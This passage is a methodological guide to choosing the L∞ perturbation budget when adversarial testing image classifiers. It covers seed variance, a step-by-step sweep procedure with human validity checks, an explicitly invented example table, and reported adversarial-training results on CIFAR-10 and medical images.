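No single ε suits all these seeds. A budget large enough for the hard ones distorts the easy ones more than necessary, at least with an attack that uses its whole budget, but one small enough for the easy ones finds few failures among the rest. The tester can instead set one upper limit for all seeds and, for each seed, keep the smallest perturbation within that limit that causes a failure.

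Ozbulak and colleagues also drew 10,000 random sets of 1,000 seeds. The success rate ranged from 38.7% to 51.2%, a difference of 12.5 percentage points, and for some attacks the average L∞ size differed by up to 8/255. With that many draws, we would expect a gap of about 12 points between the extreme success rates from sampling error alone, with most sets within three points of the average. With 100 seeds, the margin grows to about ten points either way, so two testers could easily report 40% and 50% for the same model and ε.

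They suggest leaving out the easiest and hardest seeds to stabilise results. This seems unwise for a software test, since easy seeds show where the model is weakest. Reporting the groups separately keeps this information. The tester should at least use the same seeds at every budget, so that differences between budgets do not come from the choice of seeds.

### A procedure for choosing the budget

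1. *State the purpose.* Write down the norm, the image size, what counts as a failure and, for a security test, what the attacker can do.
2. *Choose the seeds.* Take images that the model classifies correctly from every class, including some with high and some with low ratios of second to first probability. Keep this set for the whole test.
3. *Choose the range.* Include the customary budget for comparison, several smaller ones, and at least one that is probably too large. For colour photographs, 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16/255 would be a reasonable start.
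4. *Run the attack.* Use the same attack, number of steps and number of restarts at each budget. Save the images as ordinary files, reload them and check that the model still mislabels them.
5. *Measure the results.* Record the success rate, the actual perturbation sizes, at least two similarity scores and the number of distinct wrong labels at each budget.
6. *Ask people.* Have several people label a random sample of the failures from each budget without seeing the seeds or the model's answers. Mix in unaltered seeds to find out how often people disagree with the original labels anyway.
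7. *Count valid failures.* Leave out the images for which the seed's label no longer holds, and count the labels again.
8. *Report the whole sweep.* Give the results for every budget, including those that the tester rejected, and explain the final choice.

If there are too many failures to check them all, the tester can estimate the number of valid ones from a random sample. Suppose an attack produces 600 failures at one budget, and people check 100 of them at random and find 80 valid. The best estimate is 480 valid failures, with a range of roughly 440 to 520. An unchecked image may be invalid, so the tester should count labels only among checked images, and use the same number of checked images at each budget.

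### A made-up example

The following figures are invented. A tester attacks 100 seeds at three L∞ budgets, and people check every failure:

| Budget | Failures | Valid failures | Distinct wrong labels, all failures | Distinct wrong labels, valid failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 30 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| 8/255 | 60 | 54 | 7 | 7 |
| 16/255 | 90 | 45 | 9 | 6 |

Before the human check, 16/255 produces the most failures and the most labels, but half of those failures are invalid, and three of the nine labels occur only on invalid images. Among images that pass the check, 8/255 produces the most of both.

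When the budget rises from 8/255 to 16/255, the attack succeeds on more seeds but produces fewer valid failures. This can happen because the attack uses the larger budget even on seeds that had already failed at 8/255, which makes some previously valid images invalid. If the tester combines the images from all three budgets and keeps any valid failure for each seed, the total is at least 54. All the valid failures together include at least seven distinct labels. The 16/255 run may therefore still be worth keeping for the seeds that did not fail at the smaller budgets.

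The label counts still need correcting for the number of failures, by drawing 30 valid failures at random from each budget. The gap between 54 and 45 valid failures is small for a test of 100 seeds, so it would be sensible to repeat the test with new seeds and add budgets of 6, 10 and 12/255.

### How the purpose changes the choice

When a test supports a security claim, the tester should fix ε before seeing the results, based on what the attacker can do. Otherwise, the tester could pick the ε at which a favoured model looks best. The attack should be as strong as the available compute allows. The report should also show the accuracy curve beyond the claimed ε, because a model whose accuracy collapses just above 8/255 offers little protection if the attacker is slightly stronger than estimated. If some successful adversarial images are invalid, the report should give the accuracy both with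 and without them.

A tester searching for varied failures can choose ε after the sweep, based on the number of valid failures and distinct labels, even if the noise is visible. When the number of labels stops growing, it is better to target each wrong label at a moderate ε than to raise ε further, because an untargeted attack may miss labels that are already reachable.

*Retraining data.* Developers can add the altered images, with the seeds' labels, to the training data. This makes valid labels even more important, because every invalid image teaches the model a wrong answer. A larger budget also tends to cost accuracy on unaltered images. *SORA* (2026) compares fast methods of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, including its own and one called MultiGrad:

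| Training budget | SORA, unaltered | SORA, attacked | MultiGrad, unaltered | MultiGrad, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.9% | 66.9% | 87.6% | 66.5% |
| 8/255 | 79.9% | 48.6% | 80.6% | 43.3% |
| 12/255 | 72.2% | 37.3% | 73.5% | 36.7% |
| 16/255 | 67.7% | 27.1% | 74.9% | 0.0% |

The test attack seems to use the same perturbation budget as training, so accuracy under attack falls partly because a larger budget makes the test harder. That doesn't explain the loss of accuracy on unaltered images, which is about 20 percentage points for SORA when the budget rises from 4/255 to 16/255. In MultiGrad's last row, the model is 74.9% accurate on unaltered images but fails on every image under a ten-step PGD attack, probably because it learned to resist only the weaker attack used in training.

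Whether the loss of accuracy is worth it depends on the images the model will be used on. Mouton and colleagues trained models on medical images with perturbations of 4/255. On images of tissue samples, accuracy averaged over the classes fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on clean test images, but rose from 24.9% to 45.8% on images with blur, noise and similar faults. A developer should therefore retrain at two or three perturbation sizes and compare the models on clean images, on images with the faults expected in use, and on an attack that wasn't used to make the training images.
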